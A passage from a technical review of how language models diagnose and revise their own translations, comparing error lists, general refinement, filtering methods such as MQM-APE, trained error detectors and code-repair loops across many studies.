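| GPT-5.2 | +5.6 | +5.5 | −1.2 | −0.6 | +6.5 | +5.0 |

Both methods improved on the draft for all four models, and general refinement always improved it more. The gap was large for DeepSeek-V3 (6.1 points) and negligible for GPT-5.2. Most of DeepSeek-V3's gap came from style and terminology, where general refinement gained 4.9 points more.

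The list did better on accuracy for all four models, but only by 0.2 to 1.4 points, and Tan and colleagues don't report margins of error for these differences. The improvement would fit with the list drawing the model's attention to errors of meaning. For three of the models, though, accuracy still ended up slightly below the draft's, so their revisions introduced at least as many penalty points as they removed.

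Accuracy results were more favourable in a smaller human study. Translators compared DeepSeek-V3's drafts with its fourth-round revisions, passage by passage, without knowing which was which. They preferred the revision for accuracy in 50% of cases and the draft in 16%, and called the rest a tie. Nearly all of the advantage came from Spanish, where the revision won 37 of the 40 comparisons that weren't ties, compared with 14 of 27 in German. Tan and colleagues don't specify which prompt produced these revisions, so we can't tell from this study whether an error list helps.

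### The judge's scores are kinder to the list

Tan and colleagues' own automatic scores don't fully support their conclusion that general refinement "consistently outperforms" methods that list errors first. The next table gives the change in those scores after four rounds for the four models with detailed results in the appendix. The last column is for a third prompt, in which the researchers told the model to find and fix only accuracy errors, without writing a list, and to leave everything else unchanged.

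| Model | Overall: general refinement | Overall: with error list | Accuracy: general refinement | Accuracy: with error list | Accuracy: accuracy-only prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | +3.6 | +3.5 | −0.2 | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | +2.6 | +3.5 | −0.4 | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +5.8 | +2.6 | +2.8 | +2.4 | +3.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | +3.4 | +6.9 | −0.6 | +1.1 | +1.6 |

By the judge's scores, refining with the error list worked clearly better than general refinement for Qwen3-32B, slightly better for Qwen3-235B, about as well for DeepSeek-V3 and clearly worse for GPT-OSS-120B. It also scored higher on accuracy for three of the four models. The translators disagreed with the judge about which method was better for Qwen3-235B. They didn't evaluate Qwen3-32B, so human annotators might not agree with the judge's result there either.

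The accuracy-only prompt had the best accuracy score for every model. This suggests that the list's small advantage on accuracy may come from making the model look for errors of meaning, rather than from the particular errors it lists. A developer who cares mostly about accuracy might do better to ask for accuracy directly. But this evidence comes only from automatic scores, because the translators didn't evaluate this prompt.

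The published figures for DeepSeek-V3 with an error list are also inconsistent. The main text reports changes of −0.4 for accuracy, +1.5 for fluency and +0.4 for style and terminology, while the appendix reports +0.3, +2.5 and +0.7 for the fourth round. The appendix figures are probably correct, because they add up to the overall gain of 3.5 points that appears in both places, while the main-text figures add up to 1.5. So the list probably raised DeepSeek-V3's automatic accuracy score slightly instead of lowering it.

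### What a refiner changes

Tan and colleagues argue that a language model refines a draft by rewriting it into the kind of text the model would most naturally produce, while staying fairly close to the draft. They call this distribution projection. A human post-editor, by contrast, would normally find a faulty phrase, fix it and leave the rest alone. If Tan and colleagues are right, an error list would matter little to the model's refinement, because the rewriting doesn't depend on it.

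The amount of rewriting fits this view. Under the general prompt, models that revised one segment at a time typically changed 25% to 40% of the draft's tokens. The judge marked only one error per 68 words in DeepSeek-V3's drafts, so most of the changes must have been to text it had not marked.

When Tan and colleagues swapped refiners, the quality of the result depended heavily on which model did the revising. DeepSeek-V3 raised the score of Qwen2.5-14B's drafts from 64.8 to 88.3 in three rounds, above the 85.7 for DeepSeek-V3's own drafts. Qwen2.5-14B lowered the score of DeepSeek-V3's drafts from 85.7 to 75.9 in a single round. A model that repaired only errors it had correctly identified would not have done so much damage to a good translation. Both experiments used the general prompt, so a strong refiner evidently doesn't need a written error list to improve a draft substantially.

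Fluency gains don't require the source text. When DeepSeek-V3 revised its translation without seeing the original, fluency rose by 2.0 points after four rounds, compared with 2.6 under the general prompt. Accuracy fell by 3.8 points.

Tan and colleagues also measured how likely the refiner considered each text, using the average log-probability per token, once with the source and once without:

$$L(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad L(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

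Here $x$ is the source, $y$ is a translation of $n$ tokens, and $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the token $y_t$ given the preceding tokens, $y_{<t}$. After four rounds of segment-by-segment revision, $L(y)$ had risen by 0.057 and $L(y \mid x)$ had fallen by 0.175. This means the typical probability of a token rose by about 6% when the model was given only the translation, and fell by about 16% when it was also given the source.

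The rise supports the idea that models revise towards text that is natural by their own standards, but the fall is weaker evidence that they drift from the meaning of the source. DeepSeek-V3 wrote its draft by choosing the most probable next token at each step, given the source, so the draft was already close to the translation to which the model assigns the highest probability. Almost any change, even a correct one, would lower that probability.

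In another test, Tan and colleagues measured how well the model's confidence in each word of the draft predicted which words the revision would change. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen changed word had lower confidence than a randomly chosen unchanged one. An AUC of 1 would be perfect prediction, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The average over seven language pairs was 0.503.

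We can learn little about the error list from this result. Tan and colleagues don't name the prompt they used, and if it was the general one, as in the preceding experiment, the model had no list to follow. Confidence is also a poor measure of correctness. A model may be quite sure of a mistranslation because it misread the source word, or unsure of a correct word because several synonyms would also work. Tan and colleagues don't report checking whether the edits fell on the words in the self-diagnosis, which would have been a more direct test.

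### Better lists for the same refiner

The cleanest test of whether accuracy matters is to keep the draft and the refiner the same and change only the list. Feng and colleagues came close to this in the 2024 version of *TEaR*. GPT-3.5-turbo translated 200 Chinese texts into English, then listed errors using either instructions alone or instructions with three examples, as it did for the surround-sound sentence. The researchers measured the improvement with COMET, an automatic metric that compares a translation with its source and a human reference.

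The second kind of list was slightly better than the first, as its scores had a correlation of 0.20 with those from the gold-standard list, compared with 0.12 for the first kind. The translations refined with it also improved slightly more. For drafts written without examples, COMET rose by 0.04 points with the first kind of list and 0.51 with the second. For drafts written with examples, the gains were 0.13 and 0.21.

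The gold-standard list did far better on individual types of error:

| Error type on the list | Instructions only | With three examples | GPT-4 with human assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | +0.15 | +0.84 | +3.34 |
| Omission | −0.70 | −1.16 | +4.34 |
| Untranslated text | +0.45 | +18.42 | +31.09 |
| Awkward style | +0.19 | +1.09 | +1.53 |

These changes in COMET are the best evidence in the study that accurate lists matter, especially for omissions, where revisions based on GPT-3.5-turbo's own lists made the translations worse. But the columns cover different sentences, because each figure is an average over only the texts that one list flagged for that type of error. An accurate list flags more drafts that are actually bad, and those have more room to improve regardless of what the list contains.

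The choice of refiner can matter as much as the error list. In one test, Gemini-Pro translated English texts into Russian and listed the errors in its drafts. Revising the drafts from those lists raised the COMET score by 2.65 points when Gemini-Pro was the refiner and by 4.97 when GPT-3.5-turbo was. This fits the effect Tan and colleagues found when they swapped refiners.

### The list as a filter

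A list can also help by stopping the model from revising at all. *TEaR* keeps the draft if the model finds no errors in it. Feng and colleagues show how much difference this makes in the 2025 version of the study, where they compare GPT-4o mini's own error lists with XCOMET's on English–Chinese texts. XCOMET is the specialised error detector that served as a baseline in the WMT25 task.

| Method | Drafts revised | MQM penalty afterwards |
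|---|---|---|
| No revision | 0 | 3.70 |
| Prompt suggesting the draft is bad | 1,854 | 3.63 |
| XCOMET's error spans | 1,417 | 3.61 |
| GPT-4o mini's own error list | 693 | 3.18 |

GPT-4o mini's own error lists led to fewer than half as many revisions as XCOMET's, but to the largest fall in the penalty. The 693 drafts it chose to revise were worse than average, scoring 78.6 on an automatic metric, compared with 87.8 for all the drafts. The model therefore seems to have been fairly good at deciding which texts needed work, which it could do without getting every span and category right.

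The MQM penalties here come from an automatic evaluator that uses a language model, so they may be too low for texts that another language model has already checked for the same kinds of error. On the other two metrics, the model's own lists and XCOMET's led to almost the same scores. The comparison also leaves out the simple general prompt that did so well in Tan and colleagues' study.

When the list is used as a filter, whether it is empty matters more than whether its spans match the experts'. The filter helps little if the model reports an error in nearly every segment, as DeepSeek-V3 may have done. It also can't help with a draft whose error the model doesn't recognise, such as one in the wrong variety of Arabic.

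### Human annotations as feedback

*Guiding Large Language Models to Post-Edit Machine Translation with Error Annotations* (Ki and Carpuat, 2024) replaced the model's list with professional annotations. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, a family of open models from 2023, revised 1,000 translations in each of three language pairs. Each translation came from another system and had one error that a professional had marked.

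One source sentence was "The newer items are bagged only." The German draft meant roughly that new items are only provided with luggage. The generic prompt was only a request for an improved translation. A second version added a quality score, and a third included a note that "mit Gepäck versehen" ("provided with luggage") was a major mistranslation. Ki and Carpuat also tried error lists from two automatic systems, XCOMET and, for Chinese–English, InstructScore.

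All the prompts improved the translations a little, and more when they included ten worked examples. But the human annotations had no clear advantage over the generic prompt. The automatic lists were poor, but that didn't matter much either. In a sample of 200 texts per language pair, the automatic spans matched the human ones in only 12% to 21% of cases, yet with ten examples most kinds of feedback led to similar quality.

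It would be easy to conclude that accuracy is irrelevant, but the next experiment points to a different explanation. Ki and Carpuat trained the 7-billion-parameter model to revise translations, once with generic instructions and once with human error annotations. The annotations now helped in all three language pairs:

| Language pair | Untrained, ten examples | Trained with generic instructions | Trained with annotations |
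|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| English–German | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| English–Russian | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

(The figures are COMET scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column is for a model trained on all three pairs together.)

Apparently, only the trained model could use the details in an accurate list. The benefit of training over good prompting is modest, though, and clear only for Chinese–English. Ki and Carpuat trained and tested the model on human annotations, so we don't know how it would respond to an inaccurate list. A model that has learned to rely on its list might be more vulnerable to false entries than one that mostly ignores it.

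Ki and Carpuat also checked whether the words that the annotator had marked were still in the revised translation. This comes closest to testing whether edits change the listed errors, though humans made the lists, not the model. Every kind of prompt led the model to remove some of the marked words, including the generic prompt, which didn't identify them. The trained models removed many more. Because the replacement for a marked phrase may also be wrong, they asked bilingual annotators whether the trained models had resolved the errors. The judgments were mostly positive for Chinese–English and English–German. For English–Russian, about 40 of 150 judgments leaned towards disagreement, and some annotators noted that the revision had lost nuances of the source.

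When the untrained models revised 200 translations that professionals had marked as free of errors, the automatic scores fell slightly. The larger model and the detailed feedback led to the least unnecessary editing. This is another reason to give a model an accurate list, even if it doesn't use the details well.

### Correction at WMT25

The WMT25 correction task tested newer models on translations produced mostly by language models. Lavie and colleagues gave participants 6,000 translations in six language pairs, with machine-generated quality scores and error spans, and asked them to improve each translation with as few changes as possible. The main measure was the change in score on a version of COMET that doesn't need a reference translation and uses a scale from 0 to 1.

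| System | Method | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| SurreyPAI-S1 | Used the quality score to choose a model, which retranslated the text | +0.020 |
| Phrase-S1 | Ignored the error information and improved fluency, reasoning about corrections first | +0.003 |
| Baseline 2 | Corrected the translation using XCOMET's error spans | 0.000 |
| Baseline 1 | Ignored the translation and translated the source again | 0.000 |
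| Pacifico | Turned the error information into explanations, then corrected the text | −0.006 |
| Phrase-S3 | Ignored the error information and tried to correct only errors | −0.006 |
| Phrase-S2 | Ignored the error information and improved fluency | −0.010 |
| SurreyPAI-S2 | Deleted the marked words and filled in the gaps | −0.011 |

The two baselines are the most useful comparison because both used the same model, Gemma 3 27B. Correcting the draft with error spans was no better than translating again from scratch. The system that followed the spans most literally, deleting and replacing the marked words, came last. If a span is in the wrong place, this method always removes words that were fine.

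These results all come from inaccurate error lists. In the error-detection task of the same year, the smaller version of XCOMET, which supplied the spans for Baseline 2, had a character F1 of only 12%, so we can't tell from the correction task whether good annotations would have helped. Automatic metrics are also unreliable for ranking systems this close together. On BLEURT, only SurreyPAI-S1 and the retranslation baseline improved on the original translations.

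Retranslation did surprisingly well, so some of the gain from a refinement loop may come from having another try at the text. Zebaze, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *LLM Reasoning for Machine Translation*, found something similar when they trained small models to write out intermediate steps before translating. Explanations of how to translate a sentence didn't help, but records of multi-step methods, including *TEaR*, did, mainly because they contained translation attempts. This evidence is indirect because training a model on a draft and its revision is different from prompting it to revise.

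### Reasoning, code and feedback that models don't use

Accurate feedback has a clearer benefit when there is a definite mistake to repair. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen and colleagues told the model where the first mistake in its solution was. The model redid its solution from that step, and its answers improved on all five kinds of puzzle. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson and colleagues (2023) similarly found that GPT-4 repaired substantially more faulty programs when a human programmer explained the bug than when it relied on its own explanation.

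Knowing where an error is matters more for proofs and programs than for translation, where a more fluent rewrite is often better even if the original error remains. A wrong proof or program stays wrong however elegantly it is rewritten, and a wrong step also invalidates everything that depends on it.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) measures how often a model fixes a specific problem in a response with and without outside feedback. It uses a synthetic set, made by introducing four types of problem into responses to difficult prompts, and a more natural set.

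| Responses | Model | Resolved without feedback | Resolved with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Large | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Synthetic | Small | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Natural | Large | 70% | 89% |
| Natural | Small | 26% | 53% |

The large model fixed most problems without any feedback, which helps explain why general refinement is hard to beat. Feedback still cut the number of unresolved problems by about two thirds on both sets. That is a big improvement for a user who needs one particular error fixed, even though it might hardly change an average quality score.

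The small model gained more, but on the natural responses it still failed to fix 47% of the problems the feedback described. *Feedback Friction* (2025) reports that much larger models, including Claude 3.7 and Llama 4 Maverick, can also fail to correct their answers after good outside feedback. The study ruled out several possible causes, including the model's confidence, its familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning. Changing how the models sampled their answers helped only modestly.

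Models don't always act on their own error lists either. In the 2024 *TEaR* experiments, GPT-3.5-turbo listed errors in 385 drafts across four language pairs, then returned 71 of those drafts (18%) unchanged. Claude 2 did so in 17% of cases and Gemini-Pro in 4%. Some of the unchanged drafts may not have needed revision because the listed errors weren't real, but Feng and colleagues don't report how many.

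### What would a false list do?

If a refiner mostly ignores the contents of its list, a random list should work about as well as a real one. A study could test this simply by giving the model the list from a different document, or by keeping the number of errors and moving the spans to random words. Comparing the results with those of general refinement would show whether false entries do harm. None of the translation studies above included a control like this.

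The closest thing is a prompt that Feng and colleagues used for comparison. It describes the draft as a "bad" translation regardless of its quality and doesn't identify any errors. They tried it on Chinese–English drafts in which each model had already reported errors:

| Model | Draft | "Bad" prompt | Error list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 78.7 | 78.0 | 79.5 |
| Gemini-Pro | 77.9 | 78.3 | 78.5 |
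| Claude 2 | 66.5 | 74.4 | 74.7 |

Giving Claude 2 the word "bad" instead of the full error list produced nearly as large a COMET gain. Its flagged drafts were so poor that almost any second attempt would probably have helped. The same prompt made GPT-3.5-turbo's translations slightly worse, while the list improved them, so the list's contents seem to have mattered for that model. With only 42 drafts for Claude 2 and about 100 for each of the other models, small differences could easily be due to chance.

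Most of the error spans in Ki and Carpuat's automatic lists didn't match the human ones, so their study also came close to testing the effect of a false list. The automatic lists did no obvious harm to average quality. But an average can hide a few serious new errors, and a span that doesn't match a human annotation may still point to a real problem. We can't tell from either study how much damage a confidently stated but entirely false entry would do.

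### Showing the list to users

Some developers may want to show users the error list to explain what was wrong with the draft and what the model changed. Low accuracy matters most for this use, because an inaccurate list can still lead to a better translation, but it gives users wrong information about the draft.

Even an accurate list may explain only part of the revision. Feng and colleagues had GPT-4 revise its own translation of a Chinese sentence about smugglers, using a human annotation that marked the word "Smugglers" as awkward and the first half of the sentence as ungrammatical. GPT-4 rewrote the whole sentence, changing the unmarked words "may have to find new routes and methods" to "might be compelled to seek alternative pathways and strategies", which is longer and arguably no better. COMET rose from 83.3 to 84.2, but a user could not have learned from the list why the second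 half had changed.

The list can also contain errors that the model never acts on, such as the critical error in the surround-sound example. A user who wants to know what changed should compare the draft with the revision, because that comparison is easy and exact and doesn't depend on whether the model described its errors correctly.

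## What makes a self-diagnosis more reliable?

A model revising its own draft doesn't have to act on every entry in its error list. Suppose an entry describes a real error with probability $p$, correcting a real error improves the text by $g$, and a needless edit makes it worse by $h$. On average, acting on the entry helps if

$$p\,g > (1-p)\,h, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{g}{h} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

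At DeepSeek-V3's precision of 0.09, acting on the errors it flags is worthwhile only if a correction helps about ten times as much as a needless edit hurts. That is likely when the correction changes "Tuesday" to "Thursday" and the needless edit only swaps one good synonym for another, but unlikely for complaints about style, where a good edit helps little more than a bad one hurts.

DeepSeek-V3's true precision $p$ is probably higher than 0.09, because the judge missed some real errors and gave others a different category or span. Two rough estimates based on other tasks are 0.25 and 0.83. If $p$ were 0.25, the gain would have to be only three times the loss, and if it were 0.83, only a fifth of the loss.

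The probability that a reported error is real also varies within a list. In the Pali translations, 5% of reported major errors and 56% of minor ones were rejected. At those rates, correcting major errors is worthwhile even if a needless edit does almost 19 times as much harm as a correct edit does good. Correcting minor errors is worthwhile only if a correct edit does at least about 1.3 times as much good as a needless edit does harm. Telling the model to fix only the major errors may therefore be a simple improvement.

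The rule assumes that the refiner repairs every real error it tries to fix. If it succeeds only half the time, the required ratio doubles.

### Correcting errors one at a time

A false entry may be easier to recognise once the model has acted on it, because the "correction" shouldn't improve the text. Lu, Ding and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *MQM-APE* to filter out false entries. A model lists the errors in a translation, then corrects each one in a separate copy. If it marks "Jerry" as a mistranslation, for example, it might change "Jerry went to the bookstore" to "Mike went to the bookstore". The same model then compares each copy with the original translation and drops the entry if the edit didn't help. It makes each comparison in both orders, in case it favours whichever text comes first.

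Lu and colleagues tried this with eight open models on WMT22 translations that professionals had annotated. The translations came from 54 other systems, so the models weren't reviewing their own drafts. Span precision here is the share of the words the model marked that the professionals also marked.

| Model | Errors per segment, before and after filtering | Span precision, before and after |
|---|---|---|
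| Llama-3-8B | 1.49, 0.75 | 9.0%, 10.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.02, 0.75 | 16.2%, 17.2% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 2.20, 1.68 | 9.9%, 10.3% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 1.30, 0.91 | 9.2%, 10.3% |
| Tower-13B | 1.75, 0.88 | 21.2%, 21.4% |

(The professionals marked 0.67 errors per segment.)

The filter raised precision for all eight models, but only by 0.2 to 1.4 points. For Llama-3-8B, it removed half of the entries. If the removed spans were about as long as the others, it kept roughly 58% of the correctly marked text and 50% of the wrongly marked text. For Tower-13B, these two percentages were almost equal, so by this measure the filter did little better than deleting entries at random.

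However, agreement with human scores for individual segments rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points with the filter, and fell when Lu and colleagues deleted entries at random instead. They didn't measure recall, which the filter can't raise because it never adds an entry.

The filter also removed some of the style entries that models over-report. On average, 27% of the models' entries were in the category "style/awkward", compared with 12% of the professionals'. Style entries were common among those discarded, and made up half of the entries that Qwen1.5-72B discarded. That model dropped about 40% of its style entries and 24% of the others. The mix of categories still changed little, so the filtered lists still had a larger share of style entries than the professionals' lists.

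A discarded style entry can still be correct, since the model may have noticed an awkward phrase but replaced it with an equally awkward one. This matters little when the model is about to revise its draft, because an edit that doesn't improve the text isn't worth making.

The corrections that passed the filter seem to have been useful. Depending on the model, two automatic metrics both scored the corrected translation higher than the original in 40% to 64% of segments, and both scored it lower in 9% to 30%. But Lu and colleagues didn't compare these corrections with ones made from the unfiltered list, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from filtering. The extra steps produced more than twice as much text as the original error list.

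Cai and Zhu (2025), in *MQM-MSC*, check the entries without correcting them. They mask the words that the model reported as errors, ask the model to evaluate those parts again, and remove any entry for which the second verdict contradicts the first. They report fewer false alarms and better error annotations across four models and three language pairs. These results concern translation evaluation, not a model revising its own draft, and they don't show whether the shorter lists lead to better revisions.

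Masking filters out entries that the model doesn't report consistently, while correction filters out those that lead to no visible improvement. Neither is much help against a consistent misunderstanding, because the model will probably make the same wrong judgment both times.

### Training the model to annotate

Training can change which errors a model reports. In an early example, *LLMRefine*, Xu, Deutsch and colleagues (2023) trained a version of Google's PaLM 2 on about 52,000 translations in which people had marked the errors. Juraska and colleagues later trained Gemma 3 27B, a newer open model from Google, on similar data to create GemSpanEval.

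In two other methods, the model produces some or all of its own training data. In *Enhancing Machine Translation with Self-Supervised Preference Data*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2025) first trained a model on human annotations, to which GPT-4o had added explanations and suggested corrections. The model then translated new texts, listed the errors in its drafts and corrected them. The researchers trained the next error detector on these error lists and the next translator on the pairs of drafts and corrections.

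Lyu, Song and Qu (2026), in *Is Human Annotation Necessary?*, used no human labels at all. Their model generated 256 error lists for each translation, and they scored each list by its average agreement with the whole set:

$$\text{score}(E) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{E' \in S} u(E, E')$$

Here $S$ is the set of lists, and $u$ measures the overlap between two lists. The list with the highest score became the training label. The idea is that a spurious entry usually appears in only a few lists, so the list closest to the consensus should contain fewer spurious entries.

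| Model and training | Test translations | F1 with human annotations, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2, human labels | English–German, WMT22 | 0.09, 0.24 |
| PaLM 2, human labels | Chinese–English, WMT22 | 0.13, 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 27B, human labels | Japanese–Chinese, WMT24 | 0.28, 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, further training on its own labels | Chinese–English, WMT22 | 0.41, 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B, human labels | Three pairs, WMT24 | 0.40, 0.45 to 0.47 |
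| Qwen3-30B, its own labels | Three pairs, WMT24 | 0.40, 0.50 to 0.58 |

(The studies calculate F1 differently, so only the change within a row is meaningful. Ranges cover different training methods.)

For PaLM 2, precision on English–German rose from 0.05 to 0.28. If we use these figures as $p$, the gain from a correction has to be only 2.6 times the harm from a needless edit, instead of 19 times. But recall fell from 0.58 to 0.21, so the trained detector missed more of the marked text. On Chinese–English, both precision and recall rose.

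Xu, Deutsch and colleagues also used the detector to guide PaLM 2 as it repeatedly revised its own drafts. Translation quality rose by up to 1.7 points on MetricX, an automatic metric, and human evaluators significantly preferred the revised translations to those from the comparison methods. This is some of the best evidence that a better error list can improve both agreement with humans and the final text. But the researchers measured agreement on other systems' translations, and a specially trained copy of the model produced the error list, so the list isn't strictly a self-diagnosis.

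Training on human annotations doesn't always help. On Japanese–Chinese translations, Gemma 3 scored higher before it was trained to become GemSpanEval. Juraska and colleagues suggest that this is because the task is difficult and annotators' habits vary across years and languages. Even a version trained on the test annotations scored only 0.37. The researchers tested GemSpanEval on other systems' translations and didn't measure whether its error lists improved revisions.

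For Qwen2.5-14B, the improvement came after its initial training on human data. Precision rose from 0.34 to 0.52 and recall from 0.50 to 0.61. These figures are inflated because Sun and colleagues counted agreement between the model and the annotator that a translation had no errors as a correct detection. But the model also got better at finding errors, since the number of human-marked errors it missed fell from 18,267 to 14,623.

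False alarms fell by 40% with the later training data, which was more balanced and included translations labelled "no error". Sun and colleagues attribute the earlier excess of false alarms to the human training data, in which translations with errors far outnumbered clean ones. Error detectors can apparently learn to over-report errors because their training data contains few texts that need no changes.

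This method does involve a model's own drafts, although the agreement figures again come from other systems' translations. After two rounds, the translator retrained on the corrections produced first drafts that scored higher than the starting model's on three automatic metrics. In a separate test, later versions of the detector reported fewer errors in another Qwen model's translations, and revisions based on their error lists scored higher. Sun and colleagues did not have people evaluate the final translations.

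In the first round, correcting only the major errors when making the training pairs gave 81% to 87% of the improvement from correcting all errors on two of the metrics, even though about half of the reported errors were minor. Most of the benefit seems to come from correcting the major errors, but correcting the minor ones helped a little.

More surprisingly, training Qwen3-30B on its own labels worked better than training it on human ones. Lyu and colleagues warn that this may partly reflect how they measured success, since they used the same measure to select the training labels and to report their main span results. The F1 in the table is a separate figure, but it also rewards overlapping spans.

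The number of errors on each list is another reason for caution:

| Annotator | Major errors | Minor errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 9,000 | 15,500 | 24,500 |
| Untrained model | 16,400 | 16,100 | 32,500 |
| Trained on human labels | 5,400 | 11,800 | 17,200 |
| Trained on its own labels | 13,700 | 21,900 | 35,600 |

Training the model on its own labels made it rate errors less harshly but report more of them overall. In one example, the untrained model marked most of a clumsy but accurate Chinese sentence as one major error. After training, it marked the same two short phrases as the human annotator, both as minor. These labels would be more useful for revising the translation, but Lyu and colleagues tested the model only on annotating other systems' translations.

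### Asking again, or asking another model

A single error list depends partly on chance. In *GEMBA-MQM V2*, Junczys-Dowmunt (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini annotate each segment ten times. For one German headline, five runs gave a penalty of 6 points, three gave 11, and the other two gave 50 and 55 because they reported two critical errors that the rest did not.

He combined the ten scores by removing any that were far from the average, then sorting the rest from mildest to harshest and weighting them 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. For the headline, this gives a penalty of 8.5, compared with a plain average of about 17. He favoured the milder scores to offset the model's tendency to report too many errors.

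On the WMT24 data, the combined scores from ten runs had an average correlation with human judgments of 0.728, compared with 0.716 to 0.723 for single runs, a small gain for ten times the work. Junczys-Dowmunt combined only the scores. He didn't merge the ten error lists or compare their spans with those marked by humans. The translations came from other systems, and he didn't revise them.

For a refinement loop, it would make more sense to keep only the entries that appear in most runs. Lyu and colleagues' results suggest that such consensus can help. But repetition mainly removes random mistakes, so it would not help with errors a model makes every time. Prompts that trigger a second look, such as the added "Wait" that reduced the blind spot in Tsui's tests, would have the same limit.

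A model from another family is less likely to share those errors. *JABER* (2026) covers a simpler task, in which models choose the better of two responses. Models from the same family were 18 percentage points more likely than models from different families to persist with an error, with an uncertainty range of 8 to 29 points. But on one dataset, with a penalty of 0.05 for checking, accepting the first choice gave better results overall than checking it, because the further judgments were too poor at separating right first choices from wrong ones.

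Averaging the scores of several strong models can also help decide which translations most need attention. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, this average was a better guide than a single very low score. The 5% of translations with the worst averages included 59% of all translations with major errors, and 82% of that 5% had a major error. The error labels in this test came from a panel, not from the author's own review, so the figures don't show how well the ranking would match an expert's. The study also doesn't test a model's own drafts or measure quality after revision.

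### Evidence from outside the model

Running a program gives a model information that it can't get by rereading its code. In *Feedback Over Form*, McAndrews (2026) tested this with models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. A model wrote a program, and the computer ran it against the benchmark's tests. If the program failed, a refiner received the error message. The refiner had up to three attempts to fix the program, and the loop stopped as soon as it passed.

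| Writer and refiner | HumanEval (164 problems) | MBPP (427 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, no refinement | 46.7% | 59.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B refining its own code | 57.3% | 67.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B refining Qwen2.5 1.5B's code | 57.1% | 67.2% |

Feedback from running the code led to large gains, but whether Llama had written the program itself made no measurable difference. Authorship may still matter, because the Qwen model was smaller and its programs failed more often, probably including on some easier problems that Llama would have solved at the first attempt. In a single run on HumanEval, Llama repaired 30 of Qwen's 95 failed programs but only 17 of its own 88.

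The refiner's success depended heavily on the kind of feedback. On HumanEval, it fixed 50% to 67% of errors caused by an undefined name, where the message includes the faulty name, but only 4% to 24% of failed assertions, where the message may show little more than that the program returned 3 instead of 5. A failed assertion establishes that there is an error, so $p$ is close to 1, but the model still has to find the cause.

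These gains are probably larger than a programmer would see in practice. The loop used the same tests that determined the final score, so the model could keep trying until it passed. Most new programs don't come with a complete set of tests. McAndrews measured only whether the programs worked and did not compare the models' diagnoses with those of experts.

Translation has no equivalent test, because nothing can run a sentence to show that its meaning is wrong. Software can still check some details, such as whether numbers and dates match the source, required terms appear, and the text is in the right language. A reliable dialect identifier, for example, could flag a translation in the wrong variety of Arabic.

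### Leaving good text alone

*Feedback Over Form* also shows that refiners can damage correct work. When McAndrews removed the rule that stopped the loop once a program passed, the refiners broke 14% to 62% of the programs that had been correct at first. Llama broke 33 of its own 76 correct programs. Almost every further round broke more programs than it repaired.

*TEaR* relies on the model finding no errors in its own draft to decide that the draft is good enough. A translation loop needs another way to recognise such a draft, and WMT (2026) introduced a separate task for this. Systems decide whether a segment is free of errors without seeing a reference translation. A segment counts as error-free if the human annotators marked no error spans and gave it at least 85 points out of 100. The score requirement should exclude some segments in which annotators noticed a problem but didn't mark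 it.

WMT's main measure for the task is the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of error-free segments that the system labels correctly, and $TN$ is the number of faulty segments that it labels correctly. $FP$ is the number of faulty segments that it labels error-free, and $FN$ is the number of error-free segments that it labels faulty. An MCC of 1 means every label is correct, and 0 means the labels are no better than chance.

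Suppose 20 of 100 segments are error-free. A system that calls every segment faulty is right 80% of the time, but its MCC is 0 by convention. Another system calls 15 segments error-free and is right about 12 of them, which gives an MCC of 0.63. A refiner that skipped those 15 segments would leave 12 good ones untouched but also leave 3 faulty ones unrepaired. Whether skipping them is worthwhile again depends on how $g$ compares with $h$.

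The task uses translations from many systems and measures agreement with human annotators, not the quality of later revisions. It would still be a useful test for models that rarely return an empty error list.

A loop can also make the revision first and then decide whether to keep it. Xu, Deutsch and colleagues compared three rules for this in *LLMRefine*. The first accepts every revision, and the second accepts only those that the trained detector scores higher than the current version. The third, simulated annealing, always accepts a better revision and sometimes accepts a worse one, with probability

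$$P(\text{accept}) = \min\left(1,\ e^{(s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}})/(nT)}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the detector's score, $n$ is a constant set to 4, and $T$ is a "temperature" that starts at 0.8 and falls by 10% each round. If a major error lowers the score by 5 points, a revision with one more major error has about a 21% chance of acceptance in the first round and a 2% chance in the tenth. Early on, the loop can therefore accept a slightly worse version on the way to a better one. The final method, whose translations human evaluators preferred, used this rule.

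Any such rule depends on the accuracy of the score it uses. GPT-4 inflated its own scores, so it kept Yoruba revisions that were no better than its drafts. The comparisons in *MQM-APE* have a milder form of the same problem. When a model judged that its correction had improved a translation, CometKiwi, an automatic metric that needs no reference, agreed in only 57% to 80% of cases, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues got similar agreement with human scores when they used CometKiwi for the comparison instead. A separate metric may therefore be better for deciding which revisions to keep, since it also takes less compute and wasn't used to write them.
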